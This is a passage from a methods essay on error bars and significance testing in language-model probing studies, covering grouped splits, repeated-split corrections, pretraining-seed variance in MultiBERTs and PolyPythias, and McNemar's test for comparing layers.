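Gorman and Bedrick's test set had 129,654 words in 5,462 sentences, or about 24 words per sentence. Their 95% intervals treat words as independent and extend about 0.09 percentage points to either side. Even a correlation of 0.05 between tagging errors in the same sentence would multiply the variance by 2.15 and the standard error by 1.47. The intervals would then extend 0.13 points to either side, as much as the gap between LAPOS and the next-best tagger.

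Many probing datasets consist of minimal pairs, two sentences that differ in a word or two and have opposite labels. If some pairs are easy and others hard, the probe tends to get both sentences in a pair right or both wrong, so its results within pairs are positively correlated. But a probe that cannot tell the two sentences apart gives both the same label and gets exactly one right, which makes the correlation negative. If that happens with every pair, accuracy is always exactly 50%. For 40 pairs and an accuracy of 70%, the binomial formula, which treats the 80 sentences as independent, gives a standard error of 5.1 percentage points. A within-pair correlation of 0.5 raises this to 6.3 points, and one of −0.4 lowers it to 4.0.

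There is no need to estimate the correlation separately. The analyst can add up the deviations within each group before squaring them:

$$\mathrm{SE}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{g}\Big(\sum_{i\in g}(a_i-\bar a)\Big)^2}$$

Here *a_i* is 1 or 0 for item *i*, *ā* is the overall accuracy and *g* runs over the groups. Errors that occur together add up within a group, and errors that offset each other cancel. A cluster bootstrap also accounts for the grouping, by resampling whole groups. Both methods need a fair number of groups to work well. The 48 items of *Encoded but Not Decoded* form only 16 translation groups, each with an English, a Chinese and a German version. For a probe at 62.5%, the standard error could range from about 7 points, if the probe's results on the three versions are independent, to 12 points, if it always gets all three right or all three wrong. *Encoded but Not Decoded* reports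 a cluster bootstrap over the 16 groups, with 95% intervals 23 to 42 points wide for single cells of its results.

Groups also matter for the split, because if parts of one group end up on both sides, the probe can do well on the test by recognising something it saw in training. This inflates the score systematically, and error bars don't show it. A grouped split prevents this by placing each group entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set. How to define the groups depends on what the probe should generalise to.

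*Encoded but Not Decoded* shows how much probe accuracy can depend on how the data are split. If only one sentence is left out at a time, the probe still trains on other sentences with the same verb. It can then memorise that "promised" goes with the first name and "told" with the second, whether or not the network represents who leaves. The paper therefore also reports accuracy when all sentences with a given verb are left out at once. For the 24 sentences of the "promised" type, at the layer where the probe had done best, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 25.0% on Llama-3.2-1B. It fell by 42 to 67 points on all six smaller models, but only from 98.6% to 97.2% on Qwen3-14B Instruct.

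A score of 25% on a question with two possible answers is worse than guessing, and the split may be partly responsible. All eight German sentences of this type use the same verb, so leaving that verb out of training removes every German example with that answer. The probe might then learn that German sentences always have the other answer. A grouped split can make the test harder than intended when a group coincides with a label. The drop still shows that the smaller models' high scores depended on verbs seen in training.

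*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* ran a similar test and found the opposite. Its dataset has 200 pairs in which the context decides whether an act is moral, such as lying to protect a brother or lying to humiliate him. The pairs follow four patterns, which share almost no contrast words. A probe trained on three patterns scored 84.8% on the fourth, close to the 85.8% it reached when the split only kept both members of each pair on the same side. A classifier that used only the words scored 59.8% on the same transfer test.

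### Repeated splits share their data

Treating repeated random splits as independent makes the standard error too small. Researchers often do this by drawing ten splits, since a single split can be lucky, and dividing the standard deviation of the ten scores by √10. But two random 80/20 splits of the same data share on average 80% of their training examples and 20% of their test examples, so their scores tend to be too high or too low together. The spread between the scores doesn't include this shared error, and averaging over more splits doesn't remove it.

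Nadeau and Bengio, in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, derived a correction. Suppose the score from one split has variance σ², and the scores from any two splits have correlation ρ. The mean of *J* splits then has the variance

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar A)=\sigma^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{J}\right)$$

The sample variance *S*² of the *J* scores is on average only σ²(1 − ρ), because the shared part cancels when the mean is subtracted. Dividing the first expression by the second gives the factor by which to multiply *S*²:

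$$\frac{1}{J}+\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}$$

The usual calculation keeps only 1/*J*. The difficulty is that ρ is unknown and hard to estimate. Nadeau and Bengio approximate it by assuming that the error on a test item depends on that item and on the size of the training set, but not on which examples the training set contains. Two scores are then correlated only through the test items they share, and ρ equals the test share of the data, *n*_test/(*n*_test + *n*_train). This simplifies the second term to *n*_test/*n*_train, and the corrected standard error is

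$$\mathrm{SE}=S\sqrt{\frac{1}{J}+\frac{n_{\text{test}}}{n_{\text{train}}}}$$

For ten 80/20 splits, the factor under the square root is 0.1 + 0.25 = 0.35 instead of 0.1, so the standard error is √3.5 ≈ 1.87 times as large.

| 80/20 splits | Uncorrected standard error | Corrected standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.58*S* | 0.76*S* | 1.32 |
| 5 | 0.45*S* | 0.67*S* | 1.50 |
| 10 | 0.32*S* | 0.59*S* | 1.87 |
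| 20 | 0.22*S* | 0.55*S* | 2.45 |
| 100 | 0.10*S* | 0.51*S* | 5.10 |

The corrected value never falls below 0.5*S*, no matter how many times the researcher resplits the same data. The same formula works for the difference between two classifiers, or two layers, if *S* is the standard deviation of that difference across splits.

The assumption behind the correction is false in general, because different training examples produce different probes. The corrected estimate can therefore be too large or too small. Nadeau and Bengio tested the correction by simulation. They drew 500 datasets of 300 examples each from a collection of 20,000 letter images, and ran tests that should reject a true hypothesis 10% of the time. The uncorrected test over 15 splits rejected true hypotheses far more than 10% of the time. With 90/10 splits, the corrected test rejected them about 10% of the time or slightly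 less. Using more than 15 splits added little power.

They also proposed a more conservative method, which splits the data into two non-overlapping halves and runs the whole procedure on each. The difference between the two results shows how much independent repetitions vary. This method tends to overstate the variance, because a probe trained on half the data is usually less stable, and it takes five to ten times as much computation.

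In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 11 language models to detect whether an answer to a question is correct. Most of the results come from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. To show that the probes outperform measures based on entropy (how uncertain the model's output is), they ran paired t-tests across three seeds, which also determined how the questions were split, and used a stricter threshold to allow for multiple tests. All the key comparisons were significant at the 5% level.

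These tests treat the three seeds as three independent studies, although each seed only rearranges the same questions. If each seed stands for one random 80/20 split, the standard error should be 1.32 times larger. With three runs, a difference must exceed 4.30 standard errors to be significant, so it would have to reach 5.7 times the uncorrected standard error. The problem is more serious for five-fold cross-validation, which divides the questions into five parts and tests on each part in turn. Every seed then tests the probe on every question, so the spread between seeds does not include the sampling error of the questions, and multiplying that spread by a constant cannot correct for the omission.

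Cho and colleagues' conclusion still holds because the gaps are so large. On the four models with a direct comparison, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.94 and the entropy measures 0.51 to 0.60, while the sampling error with several hundred questions is only 0.01 or 0.02. Conclusions based on small differences may not hold. In one experiment with 400 labelled examples, logistic regression scored 0.894, and a simpler rule that compares the distances to the two class averages scored 0.907. This gap could be significant in a t-test across three rearrangements of the same questions, but that result would not show that the gap holds for other questions.

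### An onset that moves with the split

Small errors in accuracy can become large errors in a quantity derived from the accuracy curve. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* defines the onset of a property as the first checkpoint at which probe accuracy, averaged over the network's 16 layers, reaches 70%. It used 37 checkpoints from the early training of OLMo-2 1B, saved every 1,000 steps. For the 200 pairs in which context decides what is moral, it repeated the analysis with four seeds, each giving a different split into 160 training pairs and 40 test pairs. The onset came at step 4,000 with two seeds and at step 7,000 with the other two.

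The accuracies themselves varied much less. At step 5,000, where the average of the four curves crosses the threshold, the mean was 70.9% and the standard deviation across seeds was 2.5 points. But the curve is shallow there, rising only to 76.9% by step 36,000. The error in an onset is roughly the error in accuracy divided by the slope. If accuracy rises by one point per 1,000 steps, an error of 2.5 points moves the onset by 2,500 steps. The probe for single morally loaded words had already reached 76% by step 1,000, so an error of that size would hardly have changed its onset.

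The onset is also imprecise when we average over four seeds. After the correction for shared data, the mean at step 5,000 has a standard error of 2.5 × √(1/4 + 1/4) = 1.8 points. With four runs, the 95% interval extends 3.18 standard errors on either side of the mean, from about 65% to 77%.

This affects one of the study's claims about order. The study places moral context before syntax and describes the moral context curve as always lying between those for sentiment and syntax. The probe for correct syntax had its onset at step 6,000, but it was run with only one seed, so how much that onset varies is unknown. With two of the four moral context seeds, the onset came 1,000 steps after that of syntax. Sentiment, also run only once, had its onset at step 2,000, before moral context with every seed. The study's main argument relies on the transfer between patterns of construction, where the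 gap to the word-based classifier was 25 points, rather than on the order of onsets.

### Standard, random and shifted splits

Many language datasets come with a standard split, so that everyone trains and tests on the same sentences. This makes published scores comparable, but it also lets a field adapt to one test set. Gorman and Bedrick reproduced the published ranking of six taggers, dating from 2000 to 2018, on the standard split of the Penn Treebank, a corpus of Wall Street Journal articles. Every difference was statistically significant. They then repeated the comparison on 20 random splits.

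The random splits reproduced most of the ranking, but not the Stanford tagger's 0.13-point lead over LAPOS on the standard split. The Stanford tagger was significantly better in only 1 of the 20 random splits. On OntoNotes, a partly overlapping corpus with newly checked labels, it was significantly better in none of the splits and less accurate in 14. Gorman and Bedrick concluded that a single standard split can produce false discoveries, and recommended adding tests on random splits.

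Accuracy was slightly higher on their random splits than on the standard split, probably because they assigned sentences individually. In the standard split, the word "asbestos" occurs 15 times in one training document and only once in the test set. Splitting sentences at random can put parts of such a document in both sets, so the tagger is tested on words it learned from the same article. Grouping sentences by article would have avoided this overlap. The 20 splits also came from one corpus, so they are not 20 independent confirmations.

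Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020), in *We Need to Talk About Random Splits*, argued that random splits make the test too easy. A random test set differs from the training set only by chance, whereas users apply a model to new text. For seven tasks, they compared several kinds of split with new samples from similar sources. A length-based split put the longest sentences in the test set. For an adversarial split, they chose a cluster of test sentences far from the training sentences in Wasserstein distance, which is roughly the effort needed to turn one distribution into another.

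Two of the tasks probed BERT's sentence vectors with logistic regression. One was to detect whether two neighbouring words had been swapped, and the other was to identify which word from a given list a sentence contained. The training data came from the Toronto Book Corpus and the new samples from Project Gutenberg. The scores give the share of a random guesser's errors that the probe avoids.

| Test data | Swapped words | Word content |
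|---|---|---|
| Standard split | 0.800 | 0.520 |
| Random splits | 0.808 | 0.527 |
| Longest sentences | 0.695 | 0.232 |
| Adversarial splits | 0.706 | 0.250 |
| New samples | 0.450 | 0.279 |

Assuming that guessing is right half the time, the accuracy of the probe for swapped words fell from about 90% on random splits to 73% on new samples. Random splits overestimated performance on new samples for all seven tasks. Shifted splits gave closer estimates on average, but they still greatly overestimated performance for swapped words and slightly underestimated it for word content. Søgaard and colleagues therefore prefer several independent test sets and recommend shifted splits only when no new data are available.

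How much this counts against random splits depends on whether the new samples belong to the same population. Project Gutenberg consists largely of older books out of copyright, so part of the drop may come from their older language. A random split, grouped where necessary, is still a reasonable way to estimate how a score would vary over further sentences of the same kind, but it can't be used to estimate the score on sentences of another kind. For example, probes that Cho and colleagues trained on TruthfulQA alone averaged an AUROC of only 0.39 to 0.66 on three other question sets.

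A drop like this affects comparisons between layers if it lowers some layers' scores more than others. Søgaard and colleagues found an uneven drop when they tested a part-of-speech tagger with and without its final component, which takes neighbouring labels into account. The full version scored higher on random splits (0.962 against 0.952), but the reduced version scored higher on the new sample (0.930 against 0.927). A layer that leads by a point on random splits of one dataset could lose its lead in the same way. A researcher can check this by calculating the layer-wise curve separately for each of several test sets.

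## Pretraining the network again from another seed

Every repetition described so far uses the same pretrained network. Pretraining it again from another seed changes the activations, and therefore the accuracy of every probe at every layer.

### What a new seed changes

In BERT, the pretraining seed sets the starting weights and the order of the training examples. The examples themselves stay the same, because BERT's code chooses which words to hide before training begins (Aribandi, Tay and Metzler, 2021, *How Reliable are Model Diagnostics?*).

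In other networks, the seed also changes the training examples. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) retrained the smaller models in Pythia, a family of language models that predict the next word. The Pythia code shuffles whole documents and then packs them into sequences of 2,049 tokens (words or word pieces). A new seed therefore puts different documents side by side, so each network trains on sequences that occur in no other run.

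The label on a released checkpoint may not correctly describe what changed. At one size, the PolyPythias release includes three runs meant to vary only the starting weights. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports that these runs have the same starting weights and data order as the original. They differ from it because the optimiser, which keeps running averages of past gradients, retained a first gradient that depended on the seed. Anyone who used these runs to measure the effect of starting weights would instead have measured how a small early disturbance grows. Comparing the weights at step 0 would reveal the problem.

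Suppose probe accuracy at layer 8 of one checkpoint happens to be 0.8 points above the average for checkpoints trained the same way. Every probe trained on that layer has the same 0.8-point advantage, so rerunning the probe can't reveal the error.

*When Generative Models Act as Simulators* (2026) probed small networks, including some trained on the board game Othello. Refitting a linear probe six to ten times, with new starting weights and a new held-out split, moved its score by at most 0.0007. Such a small change can make the score look precise, but training the networks themselves from three seeds gave a larger spread.

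### The 25 MultiBERTs

The MultiBERTs collection lets researchers measure the effect of the pretraining seed for BERT-Base. Sellam and colleagues trained each of the 25 networks for two million steps on batches of 256 sequences. For each of five runs, they also released 28 earlier checkpoints, 140 in all. Training the full set took about 43,000 TPU-hours, and they estimate that each run emitted about 250 kg of carbon dioxide.

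They used the collection to study gender bias in coreference resolution, the task of deciding whom a pronoun refers to. The classifier was a two-layer network that took its input from a frozen BERT, so it amounts to a probe. They trained five classifiers on each checkpoint and tested them on Winogender, a set of 720 template sentences about 60 occupations. They measured accuracy and a bias correlation, which compares the classifier's gender bias for each occupation with official statistics on the gender of people who work in it. A correlation of zero would mean the two are unrelated.

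Accuracy was 62.6 ± 1.2% across pretraining seeds, but the bias correlation ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7. Someone with a single checkpoint could have reported almost no bias or a strong one, depending on the seed, and the accuracy would have looked normal either way.

If a new seed changes the result on each test item independently, the standard deviation of accuracy across seeds can't exceed the binomial standard error, which is 1.8 points for 720 sentences. The observed standard deviation is 1.2 points, so the 25 checkpoints may be equally good at the task and merely get different sentences right.

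### Separating the checkpoint from the classifier

Some of the variation in bias comes from training the classifier. With five classifiers per checkpoint, the averages for the checkpoints have the variance

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{checkpoint average})=\sigma_M^2+\frac{\sigma_P^2}{5}$$

where σ_M² is the variance between checkpoints and σ_P² is the variance between classifiers on one checkpoint. If the researcher instead draws five runs at random, regardless of checkpoint, their average has the variance (σ_M² + σ_P²)/5. The two expressions are equal only if pretraining makes no difference.

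Sellam and colleagues made this comparison for the bias correlation. The checkpoint averages had a mean of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.11. The averages of random sets of five runs had the same mean and a standard deviation of 0.05, which implies a total variance of 5 × 0.05² = 0.0125 for a single run. The variance of the checkpoint averages is 0.11² = 0.0121. Solving for the two components gives σ_M² = 0.0120 and σ_P² = 0.0005, so the checkpoint accounts for about 96% of the total variance. Because 0.05 is rounded, the true share could be as low as two-thirds.

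Sellam and colleagues retested five of the checkpoints with more classifiers, training 25 on each. The results for four of the checkpoints moved closer together, which suggests that part of their earlier difference was due to the classifiers. The fifth, seed 1, still differed from the others. Its mean correlation was 0.57, compared with 0.37 for seed 0, a statistically significant difference.

All of these runs used the same 60 occupations. A correlation of 0.45 over 60 points has a standard error of about 0.1, and some of that error probably differs between checkpoints. The estimate of σ_M² therefore includes an interaction between checkpoints and occupations, which a longer list of occupations might shrink.

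Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, separated the same two kinds of variation for fine-tuning, which trains the whole network further on the new task. They pretrained BERT at five sizes with ten seeds each, and fine-tuned every checkpoint five times. To estimate the variance from pretraining, they calculated the variance between the checkpoint averages and subtracted the part due to fine-tuning noise, which would otherwise make the estimate too high.

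They did this separately for each test example, scoring it 1 or 0, and averaged the variances over all examples. The table shows the results for MNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another.

| BERT size | Layers | Pretraining variance | Fine-tuning variance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini | 4 | 0.017 | 0.036 | 2.1 |
| Small | 4 | 0.017 | 0.036 | 2.1 |
| Medium | 8 | 0.014 | 0.040 | 2.9 |
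| Base | 12 | 0.010 | 0.043 | 4.3 |
| Large | 24 | 0.007 | 0.043 | 6.1 |

Fine-tuning contributed more to the variation than pretraining here, the reverse of the coreference result. This is probably because fine-tuning changes every weight in the network, whereas training a probe changes only the probe. The ratios in the table therefore don't justify ignoring pretraining seeds in a probing study.

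In the same experiment, two BERT-Base models from different pretraining seeds gave different answers on 10.6% of the examples, but the standard deviation of overall accuracy across all runs was only 0.2 points. Independent changes on individual examples are enough to explain this small spread. The two variances for BERT-Base add up to 0.053, and MNLI's development set has about 9,800 examples, so the expected standard deviation is √(0.053/9,800), or 0.23 points. Jordan's image classifiers behaved the same way.

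### Where seeds disagree most

Accuracy can vary much more across seeds when the test differs from what training rewarded. Sellam and colleagues fine-tuned the MultiBERTs on MNLI and tested them on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to detect reliance on common shortcuts. On the pairs where these shortcuts give the wrong answer, accuracy varied by nearly 20 points across pretraining seeds.

Aribandi and colleagues found a similar contrast with five newly pretrained copies of BERT-Base. After fine-tuning, the copies classified the sentiment of film reviews with 91.2 ± 0.3% accuracy. Before fine-tuning, they gave the stereotyped sentence a higher probability than its counterpart in 68.9 ± 8.0% of the pairs about religion in CrowS-Pairs, a test for stereotypes. There are only 105 such pairs, but if a new seed changed the answer to each pair independently, the standard deviation would be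 at most 4.5 points. A new seed therefore seems to have shifted many answers in the same direction, although five runs give only a rough estimate of the spread.

These tests involve no trained probe. In *MultiContrievers*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) did train probes on the MultiBERTs, to predict a person's gender or occupation from the vector for a short biography. They measured compression, the length of a code that treats every label as equally likely divided by the length of Voita and Titov's online code. Higher compression means a probe can extract the property more easily.

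Compression varied widely between the 25 checkpoints, but much less after each was trained further as a retriever, a model that finds documents relevant to a query. This training raised the compression for gender by 4 to 12 points, or 9 to 47%, depending on the seed. If a rise of at most 12 points was a 47% increase, the starting value was about 26 or lower. If a rise of at least 4 points was a 9% increase, the starting value was about 44 or higher. The original checkpoints must therefore have differed by a factor of at least about 1.7, or somewhat less allowing for rounding. This is a large range for a probing measure, though compression can vary a lot between two probes whose accuracies are both close to 100%.

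### Similar scores in different coordinates

Scores are steadier for standard linguistic tasks. In *Subspace Chronicles*, Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues (2023) probed five of the MultiBERTs runs throughout training. They added their own checkpoints for the first 20,000 steps, which gave 290 networks, and probed each for nine properties, from parts of speech to sentiment. The 2,610 scores were macro-F1, which combines false alarms and misses into one score for each class, then averages those scores over the classes. Differences between seeds were generally minor.

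Each probe was a linear classifier on a weighted mixture of all the layers, and training set the weights along with the classifier. If α_i is the weight of layer *i*, the mixture has a centre of gravity

$$\mathrm{CoG}=\sum_i \alpha_i\, i$$

which summarises how deep in the network the probe finds the property. The centre of gravity also varied little between seeds.

However, the probes used almost unrelated directions. A linear probe for a task with *c* classes picks out a subspace of up to *c* dimensions, and Müller-Eberstein and colleagues measured the angles between these subspaces, from 0 degrees (identical) to 90 degrees (orthogonal). Probes for the same task were more than 80 degrees apart on checkpoints from different seeds, but only about 60 degrees apart when two networks shared their starting weights and trained on slightly different text.

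Two networks can represent a property in the same way even if their probes' subspaces are 80 degrees apart, because the numbering of the 768 dimensions is arbitrary. Dimension 12 in one checkpoint has no particular connection to dimension 12 in another. Shuffling a network's dimensions consistently would turn the probe's subspace by a large angle without changing the network's behaviour. Networks with shared starting weights have a partly common numbering, which probably explains the smaller angle between their subspaces. A researcher can average probe accuracies over pretraining seeds, but averaging the probes' weight vectors would be meaningless.

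Ren, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *All Roads Lead to Rome?*, tried to remove the arbitrary numbering before comparing the 25 MultiBERTs. For each pair of checkpoints, they trained an invertible neural network to turn one checkpoint's sentence vectors into the other's, and measured the remaining distance. This distance was about 0.02 in layers 1 to 6, then rose from 0.03 in layer 7 to more than 0.06 in layer 12. After fine-tuning, it reached 0.12 in the upper layers.

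To check that the translation preserved useful information, they replaced the last-layer vectors of one fine-tuned model with translated vectors from another. The receiving model answered 76% of MNLI questions correctly. With vectors translated by linear regression instead, it answered 37% correctly, close to the 33% expected from guessing among three answers.

If two checkpoints differed only by an invertible linear map, any linear classifier on one would have an exact equivalent on the other, so their best linear probes would be equally accurate. This is not guaranteed when a linear translation fails, so Ren and colleagues' results give some reason to expect probe accuracy to vary more between seeds in the upper layers. However, they did not measure probe accuracy, and the distance that remains after the linear translation also depends on the size of a layer's activations, which can differ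 between layers.

### Ten seeds at five sizes

The PolyPythias suite extends the evidence to models that generate text. It has ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with 154 checkpoints per run. Like the MultiBERTs study, *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025) treats runs of the same model size as random draws from a training procedure.

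Van der Wal and colleagues probed the networks for seven properties: coreference, syntactic dependencies, named entities, parts of speech, semantic tags, sentiment and topic. Their probe mixed the layers as the one in *Subspace Chronicles* did. They tracked macro-F1, the angle between the probe's subspaces at successive checkpoints, and the codelength ratio, which compares the probe's description length with that of a probe on the untrained network. Macro-F1 began to rise around step 1,000 and was close to its final value by step 10,000 for most tasks. The subspaces kept turning after that, but by the end of training the angle between successive checkpoints had fallen to about 20 degrees. This angle is between checkpoints of the same run, so it doesn't conflict with the 80 degrees between runs in the MultiBERTs.

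They concluded that the networks' representations of linguistic information are stable across seeds. Their evidence is a set of curves with the standard deviation shaded, but they don't tabulate its values. The curves are enough to show that the seeds follow the same course, but not to determine whether a half-point gap would survive a new pretraining run. The correlations they report, 0.99 for macro-F1 and 0.98 for the codelength ratio, are between model sizes, not seeds. Such correlations are high simply because all the curves start near the level of an untrained network and rise at about the same time.

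On multiple-choice questions, nearly all seeds again had similar accuracy but disagreed on individual items. Van der Wal and colleagues measured the agreement between seeds with Cohen's κ, which is 1 for identical answers and 0 for agreement no better than chance. κ settled at about 0.5.

The probes in both studies combine all the layers, so neither study reports how much accuracy varies between seeds at each layer. A researcher testing whether layer 8 reliably beats layer 7 needs that figure or, better, how much the difference between the two layers varies between seeds.

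### Outlier runs

In two of the 50 PolyPythias runs, seeds 3 and 4 at 410 million parameters, the training loss spiked and performance dropped sharply. Van der Wal and colleagues identified these runs by looking for final accuracies more than two standard deviations from the mean of the ten seeds. This rule can miss bad runs because each one inflates the standard deviation. If two of ten runs fail equally badly and the other eight have the same accuracy, each failed run is only 1.9 standard deviations below the mean.

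Statistics of the weights, such as their average size and variance, gave an earlier sign that the two runs were departing from the others. But these statistics predicted final performance reliably only after about 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps, too late to save much computation.

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues also found an outlier among the 25 MultiBERTs, seed 13, and excluded it from their analysis because of its extreme behaviour, which the original release had not mentioned. One unusual run in 25 is 4%, the same rate as the two in 50 for PolyPythias, though the researchers used different criteria and both PolyPythias failures occurred at the largest model size.

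Outliers have a large effect on small samples. To save computation, *Convergence and Divergence* used only seeds 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, and one of these five runs was an outlier at 410 million parameters. A mean that includes such a run describes everything the training procedure produces, while a mean that excludes it describes the runs a developer would probably keep.

Some apparent outliers come from the analysis. *Refit the Probe* (2026) describes a four-layer network trained from four seeds, in which the most accurate probe was on layer 2 for two seeds and on layer 3 for the other two. Removing the probe's direction from the activations reduced performance by 12 to 14% at layer 2 and not at all at layer 3. The two layers' probe accuracies were nearly tied, so reporting the effect at each network's "best" layer would make the four networks look very different because of tiny differences in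 probe accuracy.

### Models that nobody trains twice

Public collections of repeated pretraining runs include only small models. PolyPythias, the five MultiBERTs runs with intermediate checkpoints and an older set of ten GPT-2 runs all use models with fewer than 500 million parameters. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) overlooks the last two when it calls PolyPythias the only public suite, to its authors' knowledge, with several pretraining seeds at several checkpoints. Van der Wal and colleagues mention one set with a larger model, ten runs of a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model, but its checkpoints are not public.

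Most current probing studies therefore use one checkpoint of each model. *Encoded but Not Decoded*, for example, varies only the probe seed. Three of its seven models are instruction-tuned versions of others in the study, so it covers only four pretraining runs. If each run were equally likely to show a pattern or its reverse, all four would agree one time in eight.

For a study of this kind, Aribandi and colleagues recommend limiting the conclusion to the checkpoint. That rules out claims about how language models in general learn to represent syntax. Agreement between model families can support such a claim. In one respect it is stronger evidence than agreement between seeds, because the architecture and training text also vary. But when two families disagree, one run of each can't show whether the design or the seed caused the difference.

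Researchers can also use smaller models to estimate a large model's pretraining variance. Suppose layer 8 of a large model beats layer 7 by 0.5 points, with a standard error of 0.2 from the data and the probe. If the same difference has a standard deviation of 0.4 points across the seeds of a smaller model, the combined standard error is √(0.2² + 0.4²) = 0.45, and the lead is no longer convincing evidence that the training procedure tends to produce this difference.

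Variance measured on one set of models may not carry over to another. In Zhong and colleagues' experiment, the pretraining variance on MNLI fell by more than half from the smallest BERT to the largest, so a figure borrowed from a smaller model could be too high. It could also be too low, since the only failed runs in PolyPythias occurred at the largest size. The training recipe matters too. The original BERT lies within the range of the MultiBERTs on most tasks, but it beats all 25 at detecting duplicate questions and does worse than all of them at answering questions about a passage. The original BERT trained for half as many steps on a slightly different text collection, so the spread of the MultiBERTs is only an approximation even for BERT itself.

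*Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) looks for parts of two Pythia networks that help to resolve ambiguous words. Its main analysis uses one training run with 14 million parameters and one with 410 million. The study then repeats the analysis on nine more seeds at the smaller size, which tests whether the method gives consistent results when the smaller network is retrained, but not when the larger one is.

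Checkpoints from the end of a single run are a poor substitute for runs from different seeds, because they share their starting weights and nearly all of their training history. The variation between them mostly reflects the last stretch of training. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) measured variation between both seeds and checkpoints while testing whether language models benefit from training on artificial bracket sequences before ordinary text. The average gain on standard benchmarks ranged from 1.7 to 1.9 points across three pretraining seeds, a spread well within the standard deviation of 0.5 points between checkpoints. On a test of grammar, the effect ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, so a single seed could have shown either a gain or a loss.

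A few pretraining runs give only an imprecise estimate of how much the scores vary. If the scores are roughly normally distributed with a sample standard deviation of *s*, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation is as follows.

| Pretraining seeds | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45*s* | 32*s* |
| 5 | 0.60*s* | 2.9*s* |
| 10 | 0.69*s* | 1.8*s* |
| 25 | 0.78*s* | 1.4*s* |

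A second run therefore gives almost no information about the size of the pretraining variance, but it can still show that a result is fragile. If layer 8 clearly leads in the first network and layer 7 clearly leads in the second, the training procedure does not reliably produce either order.

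## Testing whether two layers differ

A researcher with only one checkpoint can still test whether her layer-8 probe is more accurate than her layer-7 probe. If she treats both fitted probes as given, the only randomness comes from the choice of test items. Because she tested both probes on the same items, she can detect much smaller differences than she could by comparing the error bars on the two accuracies.

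### McNemar's test

Suppose the layer-8 probe classifies 854 of 1,000 test sentences correctly and the layer-7 probe 849, the half-point gap from the beginning. To test this gap, the researcher also needs to know how many sentences both probes classified correctly.

| | Layer 7 right | Layer 7 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 8 right | 830 | *b* = 24 |
| Layer 8 wrong | *c* = 19 | 127 |

The gap comes entirely from the 43 sentences that only one probe got right. If the probes are equally accurate over all possible sentences, each of these 43 is as likely to favour one layer as the other. Then *b* behaves like the number of heads in *b* + *c* coin flips, and the difference *b* − *c* has mean zero and variance *b* + *c*. Dividing the squared difference by its variance gives McNemar's statistic:

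$$\chi^2=\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

With enough disagreements, this statistic exceeds 3.84 in only 5% of cases when the probes are equally accurate. Its square root is a *z* score, with a threshold of 1.96. Here the statistic is 25/43 = 0.58 and the p-value is 0.45, so equally accurate probes would produce a gap at least this large 45% of the time. With 43 disagreements, the gap would have to be at least 13 sentences, or 1.3 points, to be significant.

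Zhu and colleagues (and Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*) print the formula with proportions of the test set instead of counts. This drops a factor of *n*, the number of test items, so the example would give 0.00058 instead of 0.58. The statistic then can never exceed 1, so comparing it with 3.84 would never show a significant difference. Card and colleagues' numerical results match the version with counts, so the error seems to affect only the printed formula.

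With few disagreements, usually fewer than 25, it is safer to calculate the coin-flip probability exactly. The probability of 24 or more heads in 43 flips, doubled to cover both directions, is 0.54. Dietterich approximates this by subtracting 1 from the absolute difference before squaring it, and the result here is also 0.54. The exact test can't reach the 5% level with fewer than six disagreements, because even five out of five in one direction has a p-value of 0.06. *Encoded but Not Decoded* has 48 items, so six items are 12.5 percentage points, and no smaller gap between two fitted probes could be significant.

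### Overlapping intervals

The 95% intervals for the two accuracies, 85.4 ± 2.2% and 84.9 ± 2.2%, overlap, but overlapping intervals do not rule out a statistically significant difference. In an example from *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016), the intervals 1.04 to 4.96 and 4.16 to 19.84 overlap, yet the difference between the two estimates has a p-value of 0.03. Readers often take overlap to mean that there is no real difference, a habit that *A “Significant” Shift in Statistical Interpretation in Ecology and Evolution* describes as ingrained in those fields.

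Two intervals overlap until the gap between their estimates exceeds the sum of their half-widths, here 4.4 points. But two independent estimates are unlikely to both be off by the full half-width in opposite directions, so the standard error of their difference, √(SE₁² + SE₂²), is less than SE₁ + SE₂. A test that treats the two layers' results as independent therefore requires a gap of only 3.1 points.

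McNemar's test needs only 1.3 points because the two layers mostly find the same sentences easy or hard. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the general formula for two models tested on the same questions:

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{diff}}=\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_1^2+\mathrm{SE}_2^2-2\,r\,\mathrm{SE}_1\mathrm{SE}_2}$$

Here *r* is the correlation between their results on individual questions. In the example *r* is 0.83, which reduces the standard error of the difference from 1.6 points to 0.66. Miller calls this reduction in variance "free" because it requires no extra data. The reduction matters most for small test sets. Wang calculates that if the analyst ignores the pairing, two models with about 50% accuracy on 164 questions must differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant.

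Greenland and colleagues also note that if one group's interval contains the other group's estimate, the difference is not significant at the 5% level. That rule holds for independent groups but not for two layers tested on the same items. If the 43 disagreements had split 29 to 14, the gap would be 1.5 points and *z* would be 2.3, which is significant at the 5% level, even though each estimate would lie well inside the other's interval.

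### Resampling the test items

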